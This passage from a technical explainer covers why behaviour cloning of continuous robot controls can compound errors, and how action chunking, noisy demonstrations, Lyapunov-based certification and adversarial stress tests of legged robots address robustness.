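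### Why copying a continuous command is harder

Ross and colleagues' analysis counts each action as right or wrong, which suits discrete choices such as turning left or right. Motor commands are continuous, and a learned command almost never equals the expert's exactly. Nearly every step would therefore count as a mistake, and the bound would be too loose to be useful. Robustness depends instead on whether small errors grow or fade.

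Simchowitz and colleagues use a strict definition of stability. Imagine running the same system twice, from different starting states and with different commands. The system is stable if the gap between the two runs after t steps is at most

C·ρᵗ·(starting gap) + Σₖ C·ρ^(t−k)·(difference in commands at step k)

where C is a constant and ρ is less than 1. Old differences then fade exponentially. The leaning robot isn't stable on its own, but with b = 1 and the controller u = −0.6·x it is, with ρ = 0.5. A robot arm is usually stable on its own if a fast low-level controller holds it at the commanded position.

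Simchowitz and colleagues prove that imitation can be unsafe even when the robot is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. Their proof uses two systems, each with two state variables. Each system is stable on its own and with its own expert, but the other system's expert would make it unstable. The demonstrations show movement only in the second variable, where the two systems and their experts behave identically, so no number of demonstrations can reveal which system the learner will control.

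Sending no commands would keep both systems stable, but it wouldn't copy the expert. Copying the demonstrated commands cancels a link between the two variables that had kept the first system stable. From then on, each step multiplies any error in the first variable by

1 + μ + a in the first system

−(1 − μ/4) + a in the second system

where μ is a setting between 0 and 0.5, and a is the learner's response to the first variable, which the demonstrations never show. With μ = 0.5, the first system needs a between −2.5 and −0.5, and the second needs a between −0.125 and 1.875. As with the reversed motor, the ranges don't overlap. The best compromise, a = −0.31, makes the error grow by 19 per cent per step in both systems, which would turn an error of 0.001 into one of about 5 after 50 steps.

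The full proof adds a nonlinear part to the task so that the learner always makes some small initial error. The theorem applies to what the paper calls simple policies, which respond smoothly to the current state, have no memory, and include no randomness that depends on the state. For any method that produces such policies, there is a problem in the family where the error in use is at least proportional to 1.05ᴴ times the error achievable on the demonstrations, up to a cap, where H is the number of steps. 1.05ᴴ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. More demonstrations reduce the initial error but not the rate of growth. This worst case was built for the proof and doesn't predict how a typical arm policy will perform.

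The result is worse for robots that may be unstable on their own, where the error can grow as 2ᴴ. The theorem covers every policy trained only on the expert's demonstrations, including policies with memory. Its construction needs about 43 state variables for a task of 100 steps, so it doesn't contradict the example of the reversed motor, where there was one state variable and memory was enough.

### Ways to stop errors from growing

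The two systems were indistinguishable because the demonstrations left out one direction of movement. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the expert's states are spread smoothly enough in every direction, ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in error. This holds even for a robot that is unstable on its own, as long as the expert stabilises it.

Disturbing the expert is one way to get such data. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the commands that the robot executes but record the commands that the expert intended, so the recordings show how the expert recovers. The data must also include undisturbed recordings, because noise alone shifts the robot away from the path that the policy should learn. Unlike DAgger, this method doesn't need to consult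 the expert again after training. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it matched more elaborate methods that do.

Action chunks also help, but only for robots that are stable on their own. While a robot executes a chunk, the policy cannot react to an error and make it worse. Suppose that each new plan enlarges an existing error fivefold and the robot's own motion then shrinks it by 10 per cent per step. A chunk needs at least 16 steps to shrink the error overall, since 5 × 0.9¹⁶ is 0.93. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the required length grows only with the logarithm of constants such as the policy's sensitivity. The robot has to execute the whole chunk, so predicting many actions and using only the first doesn't help. On the leaning robot, which is unstable, longer chunks give an error more time to grow.

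Robot tasks often seem not to meet the stability condition. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added a small error to one command at thousands of states in twelve simulated arm tasks, then replayed the remaining commands unchanged. A state counted as stable if the gap between the runs with and without the error clearly shrank by at least half over 24 steps, and as unstable if it clearly at least doubled. In each set of recordings, at most 5.5 per cent of states were stable and 3 to 31 per cent were unstable. Over the first 8 steps, 40 to 85 per cent were unstable, so the gap usually grew quickly and then levelled off.

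The constant C in Zhang and colleagues' definition allows the gap to grow at first, but the gap must eventually close. Within 24 steps it generally did not, though it could still decline slowly after that. Replanning at every step rarely made the gap shrink either. Chunking therefore probably works partly for other reasons, such as the demonstrators' habits that *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* identified.

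The theorem for simple policies need not apply to a diffusion policy either, because its randomness depends on the state. It can mix several possible responses, as the random controller did for the reversed motor. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation of their hard stable system, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than ordinary behaviour cloning, and chunks of four and eight actions reduced the error further. But purely random commands outperformed every learned policy over time, because the system was stable when left alone. Diffusion is also only a partial remedy, because a further theorem shows that smooth policies with more general kinds of randomness can still do much worse in use than on the demonstrations.

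### What a changed body adds

All these theorems assume that the learner controls the same robot as in the demonstrations, though it doesn't know that robot's dynamics. A new body adds an error that more demonstrations on the old one can't remove. If the motor is reversed, even a perfect copy of u = −0.6·x multiplies the lean by 1.7 at every step. A milder change, from b to b′, has the same effect as adding (b′ − b)·u to the old robot's motion at every step. If b falls from 1 to 0.8, every correction loses a fifth of its effect.

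How well the remedies work also depends on the new body. Disturbed demonstrations teach recoveries that work on the old body, and these help only if they also work on the new one. DAgger needs an expert who knows the new body, because an expert on the old one would label the new robot's mistakes with the wrong commands. Action chunks require the new body to be stable by itself.

### What a proof can guarantee

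In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle showed that the linear quadratic regulator loses its guaranteed margin once it has to estimate the state from noisy measurements, even with an optimal estimator. His example has two state variables, of which the controller measures one. Let f be the feedback gain, d the estimator's gain, and m the motor's real strength divided by its design strength. One condition for stability is

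1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0

If d and f are both 10, this condition fails once the motor is more than 1 per cent too strong. Together with the other conditions, it limits the stable range of m to between about 0.93 and 1.01. Higher gains can make this range arbitrarily narrow. A policy can therefore be optimal on the robot it was designed for and fail on an almost identical one, so a high reward on the training robot is not evidence of a stability margin.

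Robust control starts from a range of bodies and looks for one proof that covers them all. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step. For the leaning robot with u = −0.6·x, V = x² gives

V(t+1) = (1.1 − 0.6b)²·V(t)

For any b between 0.5 and 3, V falls to at most 64 per cent of its previous value. The proof holds even if b changes from step to step within that range, but it doesn't cover the reversed motor.

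With a neural controller, V is often a second neural network, and checking it only at sample states could miss a state that violates the conditions. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses a solver to search a whole region for such states. If a complete search finds none, the conditions hold throughout the region.

The robot must also stay inside the region where the proof applies. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) therefore certifies only a set of states with V below some value c, chosen so that the whole set lies within that region. V keeps falling, so a robot that starts in the set can't leave it and must reach the target. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) uses a similar construction for a verifier that accepts only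 box-shaped regions. Such a set can't extend past what the motors can handle, which is a lean of 10 degrees for the robot in the earlier example.

These methods have so far certified fairly small systems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a neural controller that levitates an iron ball, a system with three state variables. The controller works over a larger region than the proof guarantees. A benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions, with a small neural network approximating its physics. A proof for that network applies to a real quadrotor only if the network's errors are small enough, which has to be established separately. RMA's policy, by comparison, receives 30 sensor readings and controls 12 motors while the robot's feet repeatedly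 gain and lose contact with the ground.

Adaptive control can in principle cover a wider range of bodies, because the controller changes as it learns. But its standard proofs assume that the designer knows the sign of b, which a reversed motor changes. For learned walking policies, the evidence is still mostly experimental. *ADAPT* (2026) gives a humanoid policy a running estimate of outside forces. The policy trained with forces of up to 40 newtons, and in simulated tests with forces of up to 60 newtons, it coped better than a policy without the estimate. These tests are useful evidence of robustness, but a certificate would have to cover every such force in every state the robot might reach.

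### Searching for falls

When engineers cannot prove that a controller is robust, they can search for failures directly. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a second neural network, called an adversary, by rewarding it for making a robot fall. They first tested it in simulation on the four-legged ANYmal, using a basic walking policy on flat ground. The adversary could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. It made the robot fall every time, while four standard push tests within the same limit caused no falls in 1,000 trials.

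The two results are compatible because a random test rarely produces a damaging sequence. In a related test, the adversary could also change the robot's steering commands. It was limited to five actions a second but caused a fall in 1.38 seconds on average, or about seven actions. If a fall needed seven consecutive pushes, each in a specific one of four directions, a random sequence of seven would match once in 16,384 attempts on average. When 100 volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple the robot with joysticks, three succeeded.

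The basic policy was not trained against pushes, so it was easy to defeat. A policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons withstood stronger attacks, but an adversary with the same force limit still defeated it.

Shi and colleagues then attacked a much stronger policy, which had controlled a walking robot in a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in tunnels and caves. Their adversary could change the steering commands, add up to 3 degrees of error to the robot's estimate of its tilt, and push on the feet with up to 15 newtons. None of these attacks worked alone, but every combination of two did. Attacking the commands and tilt estimate together also destabilised the real robot, though not when the tilt error was limited to 2 degrees. Errors of almost 3 degrees occurred in ordinary indoor walking, so the robot could plausibly meet the conditions used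 in the attack.

Training can repair weaknesses that an adversary finds. After the team trained the stronger policy further, with the adversary present in 5 per cent of cases, a new adversary failed even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees, and the policy still followed speed commands about as accurately as before. In an earlier experiment, however, the team repaired the basic policy only against pushes to one side, and the next adversary toppled it with pushes to the other. A failed attack shows only that one search found no weakness, whereas a certificate rules out failures throughout the region it covers, if its model is correct.

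*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) freezes each trained policy, trains a new adversary against it, and reports the remaining performance as a standard score. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) makes small changes to the shapes of objects until an arm's policy fails, and finds severe failures that standard tests miss. A similar search over link lengths, loads and motor strengths would look for the body on which a controller performs worst within a stated range. An average over randomly generated robots can easily hide that poor performance.
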